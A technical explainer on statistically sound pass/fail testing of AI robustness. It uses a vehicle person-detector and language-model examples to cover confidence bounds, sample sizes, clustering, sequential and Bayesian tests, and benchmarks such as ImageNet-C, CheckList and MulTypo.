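1. Take a possible true rate, such as 1%, and calculate how likely a detector with that rate would be to miss 2 people or fewer in 300 scenes. For 1% the answer is 42%, so the result is quite compatible with a rate of 1%.
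2. Raise the rate until this probability falls to 5%. That happens at about 2.1%.
3. Report 2.1% as the upper bound at 95% confidence.

In general, for k failures in n trials, the bound is the rate p that solves

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = α,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. The detector passes if the bound is below the limit. In this example the measured rate is 0.67%, comfortably under 1%, but the bound is more than twice the limit, so the test has not shown that the detector meets the requirement. The 2 misses in 400 scenes used to explain the terms at the start have the same problem, with a bound of about 1.6%.

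The 95% means that if testers repeated the whole test many times with new samples of the same size, the bound would be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that this detector has a 95% chance of being good enough. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the same bound for false alarms in a tool that flags AI-written text, points out that finding no errors in an audit doesn't predict zero errors in use.

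Reports should also state whether the bound is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, which raises the upper limit for 2 misses in 300 to about 2.4%. *AgentAssay* passes an AI agent only if the lower end of a two-sided interval for its success rate clears the threshold. Its proof limits the rate of false passes to α, but the actual limit is α/2 because only the lower end of the interval matters. For the vehicle, this stricter rule would require 368 scenes without a miss, instead of the 299 required for a one-sided bound.

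Approximate formulas are risky for rare failures. The textbook Wald interval adds and subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error, which is zero when there are no failures, so after ten scenes without a miss its upper limit would be 0%. The interval in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* has the same weakness, because its width depends on the square root of the measured failure rate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) compared interval methods in simulations with small samples and high performance. In some simulations, the Wald interval contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

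The Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate towards 50%, did better in those simulations, but its error rate can exceed the stated level. A one-sided 95% Wilson bound falls below 1% after only 268 scenes without a miss. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% has a 6.8% chance of passing that test, which is above the stated 5%. The Clopper-Pearson bound is better for safety decisions because its error rate never exceeds the stated level if the trials are independent.

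### How many scenes to test

The smallest possible test allows no misses. A detector with true rate p gets through n independent scenes without a miss with probability (1 − p)^n. To keep false passes at or below α, the tester needs (1 − p)^n ≤ α when p is the permitted rate. Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − p) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p).

For a limit of 1% and 95% confidence, this is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.07, so the tester needs 299 scenes. The same limit requires 230 scenes at 90% confidence and 459 at 99%. A limit ten times lower requires roughly ten times as many scenes. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems by the consequences of their failures, lists 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials for limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. If n scenes produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

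One miss ends the 299-scene test, even for a good detector. A plan that allows misses needs more scenes but is kinder to good detectors:

| Scenes | Misses allowed | Passes if true rate is 0.1% | Passes if 0.2% | Passes if 0.5% | Passes if 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 55% | 22% | 5% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 76% | 32% | 5% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 87% | 39% | 5% |

All three plans protect people in the yard equally well, since a detector with a miss rate at the limit passes each about 5% of the time. They differ in how often they reject a good detector. A detector that misses half the permitted share of people is more likely to fail than pass under any of them. To give it a 90% chance of passing, the tester would need about 2,550 scenes and could allow 17 misses. The manufacturer should therefore estimate the true miss rate from development data before choosing a plan. If that rate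 is close to the limit, improving the detector may cost less than staging another 2,000 wet-night scenes.

Sample sizes between the steps can be wasteful. With 400 scenes, the detector still fails the test if it misses one person, because one miss gives a bound of about 1.2%. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.1% passes this test 67% of the time, compared with 74% for 299 scenes. The extra scenes give a lower bound if the detector misses nobody, but they also make a false fail more likely.

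Comparing two systems takes larger samples than checking one system against a limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, did the calculations for both kinds of test on AI model safety. Detecting the difference between harmful-answer rates of 0.5% and 1% takes about 3,679 prompts per model at 80% power. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, has only 22.6% power for that comparison. But if a model answers all 520 safely, the upper bound on its harmful-answer rate for prompts of that kind is 0.57%, so the set is large enough to show that the rate is below 1%.

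### Comparing the measured rate with the limit

The pass rule in the draft of Part 3 of ISO/IEC's robustness series compares the measured failure rate, rather than an upper bound on it, with the threshold. The rule doesn't set a sample size or a confidence level.

With few scenes, this rule favours weak systems. Consider a detector that misses 2% of people, twice the permitted rate. In 10 scenes, it has an 82% chance of missing nobody and passing with a measured rate of 0%. Its chance of passing falls to 36% with 50 scenes and to 6% with 300, where the rule allows up to two misses. This gives providers an incentive to test less. Under the exact test with 299 scenes, the same detector has a 0.2% chance of passing.

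In large samples, the measured rate is close to the bound. If a detector misses 270 people in 30,000 scenes, the measured rate is 0.9% and the bound is just under 1%. But testers rarely have that many scenes for corner cases.

Another of the draft's methods, based on reliability engineering, comes closer to a proper test. It treats robustness as a statistical hypothesis and compares the estimated probability of a violation with a critical level set beforehand. But its pass rule doesn't include a confidence level either.

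An assessor can add a stricter rule without conflicting with the draft. The upper bound is always higher than the measured rate, so a system whose bound is below 1% also passes under the draft. To add the rule, the assessor only needs to state in the test protocol that the tester will compare the 95% upper bound, not the measured rate, with the threshold.

### Several corner cases

Suppose the manufacturer has 20 corner cases, each with its own 1% limit, and the detector must meet all of them. Testing each case at the 5% level keeps the chance of accepting a bad detector at or below 5%, because a detector that exceeds any limit must still pass the test for that case.

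Suppose the detector is good in 19 cases but misses 1% or more in the twentieth. It can pass overall only if it also passes the test for the twentieth case, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. If it is bad in several cases, it must falsely pass all of those tests, which is no more likely. The overall risk of a false pass therefore stays at or below 5% without any correction for multiple tests. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

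False fails are a much bigger problem. A detector with a true rate of 0.1% in every case, ten times better than required, gets through one test of 299 scenes 74% of the time, but through all 20 only about 0.25% of the time. Plans that allow misses restore the power:

| Scenes per case | Misses allowed per case | Scenes in total | Good detector passes all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5,980 | 0.25% |
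| 473 | 1 | 9,460 | 18% |
| 628 | 2 | 12,560 | 59% |
| 913 | 4 | 18,260 | 95% |

Tripling the number of scenes raises the chance of success from almost zero to 95%. A manufacturer who budgets for only the smallest test in each corner case will almost certainly have to test again.

Schweighofer and colleagues control false passes more strictly by setting one family-wise significance level for all the minimum requirements together, which limits the chance of even one wrong conclusion among the tests. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. With 20 corner cases, each test has a significance level of 0.25%, and the number of scenes required without a miss rises to ln(0.0025) / ln(0.99), or 597 per case.

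A tester does not need this correction for an all-or-nothing decision, but does need it to state with 95% confidence that several bounds all hold. For example, a certificate might list an upper bound on the failure rate for each of 20 corner cases so that customers can see where the detector is weakest. If each bound has 95% confidence and the samples are independent, the chance that at least one bound is below the true rate for its corner case can be as high as 64%.

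The correction is also necessary if the manufacturer may drop the cases that the detector fails. Suppose it tests 20 types of bad weather, passes three and sells the vehicle for use in those three. A detector that fails too often in all 20 could pass a few by luck, and it would no longer have to pass the others. The 597 scenes per case that Bonferroni requires protect against this, but a detector with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have only a 55% chance of passing any one case.

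### Frames from the same clip

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Groß, Jöckel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable AI / ML Testing by Systematic Assessment of Test Data Quality*, list independence among the conditions for a binomial confidence interval. The test data must also come from the same distribution as the data the system receives in use, and the tester must register the hypotheses in advance. The researchers note that AI tests often do not meet the requirements of statistical tests.

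Suppose the 300 "scenes" are frames from 30 video clips, ten from each, and the detector finds everyone. If a clip shows a worker in a reflective jacket close to a lamp, all ten frames are easy. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results within a clip are. When ρ is 0, results from the same clip are no more alike than results from different clips, and when ρ is 1, every frame in a clip gives the same result. The usual correction divides the number of frames by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per clip. With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 300 frames provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 5.3%.

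Kaur calls this correction a first approximation because the Clopper-Pearson method needs a whole number of independent trials, which an effective sample size is not. A beta-binomial model, which lets the miss rate vary between clips, is more rigorous. It gives a bound of about 3.4% for the 30 clips with the same correlation of 0.5. The two methods' results differ considerably, but neither supports a limit of 1%.

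If the detector missed nobody, the results cannot show whether its misses come in clusters. The tester has to estimate the correlation from an earlier version's failures, assume a cautious value, or avoid the question by counting clips instead of frames. With no misses in 30 independent clips, the upper bound on the share of clips with a miss is 9.5%, and the same bound applies to the average miss rate per frame. It needs no assumption about correlation within clips, but the clips must be independent of each other, and 30 clips from one wet night may not be.

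More frames from the same clips hardly help. With ρ = 0.5, even a thousand frames per clip would give an effective sample of just under 60. To show a rate below 1%, the manufacturer needs about 300 separate encounters, and one frame from each is enough.

Anglin examined a similar structure, texts grouped by writer, and found that correcting the sample size alone did not produce accurate intervals. The degrees of freedom also need adjusting, because 30 writers provide little information about how much writers differ, however many texts each wrote.

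Correlated questions can greatly widen a published benchmark's margin of error. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests whether language models can recommend maintenance for industrial equipment, and builds about 45 questions from each underlying rule. Results within a rule correlate at around 0.9, so the benchmark is only as informative as about 130 independent questions. At an accuracy of 75%, accounting for this correlation raises the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Three leading models that scored within a point of each other are therefore statistically indistinguishable.

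### Systems that answer differently each time

Unlike the vehicle's detector, which gives the same image the same score every time, a language model may respond differently to the same input, because it usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones. Suppose the manufacturer adds a language-model assistant that turns drivers' spoken orders into commands for the vehicle. The same order might work once and fail the next time, so the tester has to decide which orders to try and how many times to repeat each.

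A single run per task can give a misleading score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of AI agents on software-repair tasks. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero did not remove the variation. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test points with identical settings. The agent passed 15 points every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

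Repeated runs of the same task are not independent trials. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge each item ten times and found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between the repeated judgements. At those correlations, ten runs give only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent runs. If the correlation is ρ, no number of repeats can give more information than 1/ρ independent runs, which is 2 when ρ is 0.5. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, has 6,750 runs of 225 short scenarios. Treating every run as independent would have made its standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

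The right test design depends on the claim, so the first two findings, which favour repeating runs, don't necessarily conflict with the others, which show how little a repeat adds. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from generalized accuracy, which extends to similar questions outside it. If the claim covers only a fixed list of tasks, chance enters only through the runs, and repeating them reduces the uncertainty. A claim about all the orders that drivers might give is also uncertain because of which orders were chosen for the test, and only adding new orders reduces that part of the uncertainty.

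With a budget of 300 runs, a tester who wants to bound the assistant's overall failure rate should draw 300 orders at random and run each once. Each trial includes both sources of chance, the trials are independent, and the Clopper-Pearson bound applies. If the tester instead runs 60 orders five times each, and runs of the same order have a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 4.2 and the 300 runs give about as much information as 71 independent ones. If no run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 4.1%. Repeats are still useful for finding orders that sometimes fail. Keller and colleagues show where the variation comes from with a mixed model, a regression that estimates the difficulty of each question separately.

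The requirement must also define success over several attempts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates three measures. Pass@1 is the chance of success on one attempt, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the assistant handles a certain order correctly 90% of the time, pass@5 is above 99.99% and pass^5 is 59%. A programmer who can discard bad attempts may reasonably use pass@5. It is irrelevant for a vehicle that carries out every command, because one wrong command can cause an accident.

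Reports often leave unclear what counts as a trial. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which states that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. A reader can calculate an interval for the share of prompts, from 0.33% to 3.09%, but not for the share of responses, which is what users encounter. Kaur also counts a hundred prompts from one expert as a single trial if the expert adapts each prompt to the last answer. A second trial must start again with a different person or random seed, without any information from the first.

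### Testing until the system passes

Suppose the detector misses one person in 299 scenes. The tester knows that 473 scenes with one miss would be enough and records another 174. If there is a second miss, the tester continues to 628. Each plan is valid alone, but together they give the detector three chances to pass. If its true miss rate is exactly 1%, it has a 9.3% chance of passing at one of the three points, nearly double the stated 5%. With no limit on extensions, such a detector would eventually pass.

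Starting again with a new sample is no better. A detector with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 299 scenes without a failure, so the chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts is about 40%. If the provider reports only the last attempt, it looks like an ordinary pass. A developer who submits ten almost identical versions and keeps the one that passes has the same advantage.

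The 5% limit describes how often a procedure passes bad detectors, and a procedure that gives detectors more chances to pass will pass bad ones more often. Two manufacturers with identical results, one miss in 473 scenes, can therefore get different verdicts because one of them originally planned to stop at 299, although this may seem unfair. The manufacturer can keep the option of extending a test by including it in the plan and accounting for the extra chances.

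### Sequential designs

The simplest such plan divides α among a fixed number of checks. With two checks at 2.5% each, the detector passes if it misses nobody in 368 scenes. Otherwise the tester continues to 555 scenes, and the detector passes if it has missed at most one person in total. The total risk of a false pass is at most 5%. The first stage takes 368 scenes instead of 299, but a single miss no longer ends the test.

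Other designs let the tester check after every scene. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses them to raise an alarm when software loses track of an object in video. The formal requirement is that, if the null hypothesis is true, the chance of the test ever rejecting it is at most α, so the tester can stop whenever they like.

Betting provides a way to construct such a test. The tester starts with €1 of imaginary money and bets against the null hypothesis that the detector misses at least 1% of people. One possible bet, designed for a detector with a true rate of 0.1%, works as follows:

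- After each person found, multiply the money by 0.999/0.99, a gain of about 0.9%.
- After each miss, multiply it by 0.001/0.01, which leaves a tenth.
- Pass the detector when the money reaches €20.

If the true miss rate is exactly 1%, the expected factor is 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, so the bet is fair. At higher miss rates, the tester loses money on average. Someone who starts with €1 in a fair or losing game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching €20. The chance of a false pass is therefore at most 5%, even if the tester checks the total after every scene.

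With no misses, the detector passes after 332 scenes. One miss raises the total to 587, compared with 473 under a fixed plan that allows one. The test needs these extra scenes because it lets the tester stop at any time. A bolder bet, chosen on the assumption that the detector never misses, reaches €20 after 299 scenes, the same number as in the simplest fixed test, but a single miss leaves the tester with nothing. The tester must choose each bet before seeing the scene it applies to.

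Researchers have extended this method to less orderly testing. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) observes that practitioners often use as few as 10 to 50 test cases and decide what to try next, and when to stop, as they go. It uses two competing null hypotheses. The model's null hypothesis is that every sufficiently large subgroup meets a minimum level of performance, and rejecting it means the auditor has found a weakness. The auditor's null hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will eventually find a weakness, and rejecting it means the system has passed this particular audit. A pass depends on the auditor's skill, so it is a weaker claim than a failure rate below 1% in a random sample.

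*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies betting to failures that testing has not yet revealed. The tester continues until the evidence shows that the probability of such failures is below a chosen target. A proof in the paper shows that testing ends soon after the true probability falls below the target, because the imaginary money then grows exponentially.

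### Bayesian bounds

A manufacturer might prefer to know how probable it is that the miss rate is below 1%. Bayesian methods give this probability, but they require a prior, a description of how plausible each miss rate was before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, 2 misses in 300 scenes give a 58% probability that the true rate is below 1%. With no misses, 298 scenes are enough for a 95% probability, almost the same number as before.

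The agreement depends on that prior. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice when little is known in advance, gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100% and reaches 95% after only about 190 scenes without a miss. If the manufacturer starts from the uniform prior and counts 100 clean simulated scenes as equal to real ones, it needs 198 real scenes without a miss. Counting them this way is legitimate if simulation predicts real failures, but otherwise it just lets the manufacturer avoid 100 real tests. The tester should therefore fix the prior before the test and show how the result changes under a less favourable one.

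Kaur separates the evidence from the prior with a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two possible rates explain the result. For 299 scenes without a miss, the ratio between a rate of 0.5% and one of 1% is about 4.5. If the two rates seemed equally likely before the test, the higher one still has an 18% probability afterward, even though the detector has passed at 95% confidence. A result that includes a miss can also favor the lower rate. One miss in 520 scenes does, because a detector with the higher rate would miss about five people.

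The ratio the tester should demand depends on how bad each error would be. If a false pass is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates seem equally likely at first, the evidence has to favour the lower rate by a factor of 100. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 trials without a failure, three times as many as the standard test. The manufacturer and the people in the yard may well disagree about the factor of 100, but they have to state their factors to do the calculation.

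Once the tester has chosen a prior, the Bayesian probability does not depend on why testing stopped, so some testers conclude that they can keep testing until it reaches 95%. The resulting 95% figure is correct on average over detectors whose failure rates vary as the prior describes, but it does not limit how often a detector with a failure rate of 1% will pass. An assessor who has promised such a limit should use a sequential test for the decision, and can report the Bayesian probability beside it.

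## Measuring performance drops and responses to controlled changes

The detector might miss the same people on a dry night as it does in heavy rain, so its failure rate in the rain does not show how many failures the rain caused. A tester finds out by comparing results with and without the rain. There are two ways to measure the difference.

One measure of robustness is the drop in performance between conditions. If a detector finds 99.7% of people on dry nights and 98.9% on wet ones, the drop is 0.8 percentage points. Calculating it requires labeled data, because the tester has to know which people were actually present. ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 describes this approach as especially useful for conditions outside the domain.

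The alternative is to alter each input in a defined way, specify in advance how the output should change, if at all, and measure the share of inputs whose outputs don't match that expectation. The draft recommends this method when the tester understands the disturbance well enough to model it, and mainly for conditions inside the domain.

The two measurements can give different results. If water drops on the lens make the detector miss 20 people it had found and find 20 others it had missed, the performance drop is zero, but 40 outputs have changed.

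A system can also have a small drop and still perform poorly. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% accuracy and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The first has the smaller drop but makes more errors in both conditions. A manufacturer therefore needs to set a minimum performance level as well as a limit on the drop. It can derive one from the other. For example, if the detector normally misses 0.3% of people and may miss 1% in corner case A, the permitted drop is 0.7 percentage points.

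### Stability and sensitivity

ISO/IEC's draft describes two expectations a tester can set for a changed input: stability, where the output must not change, and sensitivity, where it may change only within a limit. For a wet lens, a stability test might require the vehicle to make the same decision to slow down, and a sensitivity test might allow the detector's score to fall by at most 0.10. If the score falls from 0.80 to 0.52 but the vehicle still slows down, the system passes the stability test and fails the sensitivity test.

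AESIA uses "stability" and "sensitivity" differently from ISO/IEC. It defines stability as the degree to which the output may change in a controlled way, and associates it with classification. It associates sensitivity with numerical outputs, such as the dose from an AI-controlled insulin pump, which must stay within the manufacturer's recommended limits. In another of its examples, a system that detects false reports must respond uniformly to small changes in wording. The guide calls this sensitivity, but under the ISO/IEC definition it is stability. A test protocol should therefore state the expected response in full, for example "the category must stay the same".

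### Testing without labels

Metamorphic testing can measure stability and sensitivity without labels. The tester can take 10,000 unlabelled images from customers' yards, mirror each one left to right and count how often the vehicle's decision changes. A mirrored yard contains the same people at the same distances, so whenever the decision changes, the detector was wrong about one of the two images.

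The relation can also specify the direction in which the output may change. If the tester pastes a second, clearly visible person into an image, the score for the presence of a person should not fall by more than a small tolerance.

A detector that never reports a person passes the mirror test, so the manufacturer still needs labelled data to show that the detector finds people.

### Analysing pairs

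With labels and two versions of each image, the tester can sort the pairs into four groups. In this invented example, the tester runs an early version of the detector on 1,000 independent photographs of a dummy, first as taken and then with artificial water drops added.

| | Found with drops | Missed with drops |
|---|---|---|
| **Found without drops** | 870 | 30 |
| **Missed without drops** | 10 | 90 |

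The detector finds 900 dummies without the drops and 880 with them. Call the cases it got right before the change and wrong after it b, and the reverse c. Here b = 30 and c = 10, and the performance drop is

(b − c) / n = (30 − 10) / 1,000 = 2.0 percentage points.

To find the uncertainty, give each pair +1 if the change loses the dummy, −1 if it gains it and 0 otherwise. The mean of these values is the drop. The mean of their squares is (b + c)/n, so their variance is (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)². Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the standard error:

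√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(40 − 0.4) / 1,000 = 0.63 points.

The one-sided 95% upper bound on the drop is 2.0 + 1.645 × 0.63, or about 3.04 points. If the manufacturer set a limit of 3 points before the test, the detector narrowly fails. It would pass under the thresholding rule in ISO/IEC's draft, which compares the measured drop of 2.0 points with the limit.

Pairing makes the estimate more precise because the 90 dummies that the detector misses both times add no uncertainty. If the tester had used 1,000 photographs without drops and 1,000 different ones with drops, the same percentages would have given a standard error of 1.40 points and an upper bound of 4.3 points.

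The formula is an approximation and is inaccurate when few outputs change. If no outputs change in 1,000 pairs, it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the drop is certain to be exactly zero. The drop cannot exceed the share of cases that go from right to wrong, so the tester can instead use the exact binomial upper bound on that share, which is about 0.3% when there are no such cases in 1,000.

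Without labels, a tester could still count the 40 changed outputs in the table but could not tell which were losses. As long as the right answer stays the same, the drop cannot be larger than the share of changed outputs, so the tester would know that the drop in this sample was at most 4 points.

### Has performance changed, or is the drop small enough?

McNemar's test is the standard test for paired results, but the manufacturer cannot use it to answer its question. Under the null hypothesis, the water drops make no difference overall, so each of the 40 changed cases is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c) = 400/40 = 10, well above the 3.84 needed at the 5% level. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time, so performance has changed.

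A non-inferiority test asks whether the drop is small enough. Its null hypothesis is that the true drop is 3 points or more, and the detector passes only if the upper bound is below 3. The two tests can give opposite answers, as these invented results show:

| Pairs | b | c | Drop (points) | McNemar: has performance changed? | Upper bound (points) | Drop shown to be under 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
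| 100 | 4 | 1 | 3.0 | Not shown | 6.6 | No |
| 1,000 | 30 | 10 | 2.0 | Yes | 3.04 | No |
| 10,000 | 300 | 200 | 1.0 | Yes | 1.4 | Yes |

Misreading the test with 100 pairs is dangerous because a provider could truthfully report "no statistically significant drop" even though the results are compatible with a drop of more than 6 points. With 10,000 pairs, McNemar's test detects a real drop that is well within the limit. A provider who relied on McNemar's test would therefore again benefit from testing less.

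The non-inferiority test needs a large sample when the true drop is close to the limit. If the true drop is 2 points and the detector changes its output on 4% of pairs, the tester needs about 2,450 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the drop is below the 3-point limit.

### ImageNet-C and CheckList

An older paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), shaped how researchers make these measurements. It introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial damage, including noise, blur, snow, fog and compression, to a standard collection of photographs at five levels of severity. To calculate a model's "corruption error" for each kind of damage, a tester adds up its error rates over the five levels and divides the sum by the total for AlexNet, an older network. The division adjusts for differences in difficulty,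 since fog is harder for models than a change in brightness.

The newer networks did better on damaged images mainly because they did better on all images. ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9% on clean photographs, compared with 43.5% for the older AlexNet, and its average corruption error was 76.7% of AlexNet's. But when Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only how much each network's accuracy fell from its own level on clean images, they found almost no progress in robustness from AlexNet to ResNet.

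Their second dataset, ImageNet-P, measures stability. It turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames, for instance by tilting it slightly further each time, and counts how often the model's answer changes, which can be done without labels.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied similar tests to language with CheckList, which ISO/IEC's draft uses as an example. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer and checks that the answer stays the same. A directional test makes a change that should shift the answer in one direction, such as adding "You are lame." to a complaint about an airline, and checks that the system does not rate the text as more positive.

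CheckList was applied to commercial systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that classify text as positive or negative. Swapping two neighbouring letters changed the classification of 5.6%, 10.2% and 10.4% of tweets respectively. Adding random web addresses and user names changed 9.6%, 13.4% and 24.8%. After negative phrases were added, Google's system rated 34.6% of the texts noticeably more positive. The systems date from 2019 and 2020, so the figures are out of date, but the test types are still in use.

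### Severity curves

Testing at a single level of disturbance shows only whether the system passes at that level. A tester can find where the system stops meeting the requirement by increasing the severity in steps. In this invented example, the improved detector is allowed to miss at most 1% of people, and the tester covers an increasing share of the lens with artificial dirt in 2,000 independent scenes.

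| Lens covered | People missed | Failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 4 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 4% | 8 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 6% | 14 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 8% | 26 | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 60 | 3.0% | 3.7% |

The measured failure rate crosses 1% at about 7% coverage. Its upper bound crosses 1% between 4% and 6%, so the manufacturer can claim that the detector meets the requirement with up to 4% of the lens covered. If lenses in customers' yards reach 5% by the end of a shift, someone has to clean them before the shift ends.

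If the tester starts with the mildest level and stops at the first failure, checking several levels doesn't raise the risk of a false claim. A claim can be false only if the detector passes, by luck, the first level at which it is too weak, and each test limits that risk to 5%.

Testers should express severity as a physical quantity where possible. "Severity 3" in ImageNet-C does not correspond to a rainfall in millimetres, and testers sometimes choose a level for convenience. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, used level 3 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong for their task. This is sensible for comparing models, but the manufacturer can't tell from a pass at level 3 which weather the detector can handle.

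### Combined perturbations

Conditions such as dirt, rain and motion blur may do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a detector misses 0.2% of people in clean images, 0.6% with artificial rain and 0.8% with motion blur. Rain adds 0.4 percentage points and blur adds 0.6, so if the effects simply added up, the detector would miss 1.2% with both. If it misses 4%, the combination adds another 2.8 points that separate tests of rain and blur would not have revealed.

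The order of the changes can matter as well. Rain falls in front of the camera, so the vehicle's movement blurs the raindrops too. A program that blurs the image first and then adds sharp drops creates a picture no camera would produce. For formal proofs, AESIA recommends perturbations that give the same result in any order. For realistic images, however, the tester should apply the changes in the order they would affect a real image: weather, lens, sensor, then compression.

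A test can combine corruptions by accident. ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed files, so every image with added noise also has slight compression damage. The tester should compress the "clean" images the same way, or the measured effect of the noise will include the effect of compression.

### Recent work on vision models

The most systematic recent studies concern vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 of these models in 133 altered conditions. It used 869 questions from MMBench, which depend heavily on the image, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which require more reasoning.

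How bad an image looked to people was a poor predictor of how much performance dropped. On MMBench, a mild frosted-glass blur lowered the scores of nine models by 8.1 points on average, while a severe reduction in brightness lowered them by only 1.6. Artificially enlarging the image or distorting its geometry caused the largest drops, up to 34 points. A manufacturer who tests only the conditions that look worst may therefore overlook a harmful resizing step in its own software.

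Not every large drop in performance is a failure of robustness. Turning images upside down reduced performance more than 39 of the 42 severe corruptions did, and inverting the colours reduced it by 10.1 points. The study kept each question and its expected answer fixed, but these changes may alter the right answer if a question asks which object is on top or what colour a car is.

Saxena and colleagues also tested the models without any image. One small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, scored 31.5% on MMMU-Pro with the image and 7.1 points less without it. Its largest drop from a damaged image was 7.4 points, so it did no better with that image than with none. The largest of 133 estimates is likely to be partly due to chance, so a tester should repeat such a finding on new questions.

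Altering an image can also improve the score. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models with 19 corruptions at five levels and found that mild damage sometimes raised accuracy while making the models' answers less reliable. The paper therefore analyses questions that a model originally got right separately from those it got wrong. In the notation above, b = 25 and c = 35 would raise accuracy by 1 percentage point over 1,000 cases, yet the detector would miss 25 people it had found before. The manufacturer should report b and c as well as the drop, and find out what those 25 people have in common.

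Sui and colleagues also found cases where the model's answer stayed the same while its probabilities moved towards the wrong options. A test that only checks whether the answer changes can't detect this. They selected their 849 questions from 4,000 because these tended to produce different answers under corruption, so the set is unsuitable for estimating an ordinary failure rate.

### Typing errors and rewording

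Typing errors are the text equivalent of noise. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built MulTypo, a program that imitates human typing mistakes by replacing a letter with a neighbouring key, inserting or omitting a letter, or swapping two letters typed by different hands. It is more likely to put errors in longer words. It leaves numbers unchanged because a wrong digit could change the right answer to a calculation.

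One study tested 18 language models on texts with typing errors in 0%, 10%, 40% and 70% of the words. The errors had little effect on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but they badly hurt mathematical reasoning. The Qwen models' scores there fell from about 40% to 27% when 70% of the words had errors. Averages over languages hid large differences. With errors in 10% of words, the Gemma models improved slightly in English, from 56.4 to 57.5, but lost 10.6% of their score in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian.

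The results depended as much on the kind of error as on the number. Zhao and colleagues compared MulTypo with random letter changes and with corrections taken from Wikipedia's edit history. These are one Gemma model's scores on mathematical problems:

| Words with errors | Random changes | Wikipedia edits | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

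Human judges found MulTypo's errors more natural than random ones in nearly every language. In English, they accepted an average of 10 of 15 sentences with MulTypo's errors, compared with about 5 with random errors. Zhao and colleagues say the harm from MulTypo generally falls between that of the other two methods, but at 70% it was the least harmful of the three on all five tasks. Part of the reason may be that some of the Wikipedia edits replace whole words with others of a different meaning. Even so, a provider who tested only with MulTypo could overestimate how well this model handles real mistakes.

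Rewording instructions appears to do less harm than misspelling them. *Code Roulette* (2025) altered instructions for writing programs and measured how similar the resulting programs were to the originals. Typing errors changed the programs far more than synonyms or paraphrases did. Similarity doesn't measure correctness, though, since two very different programs may both work.

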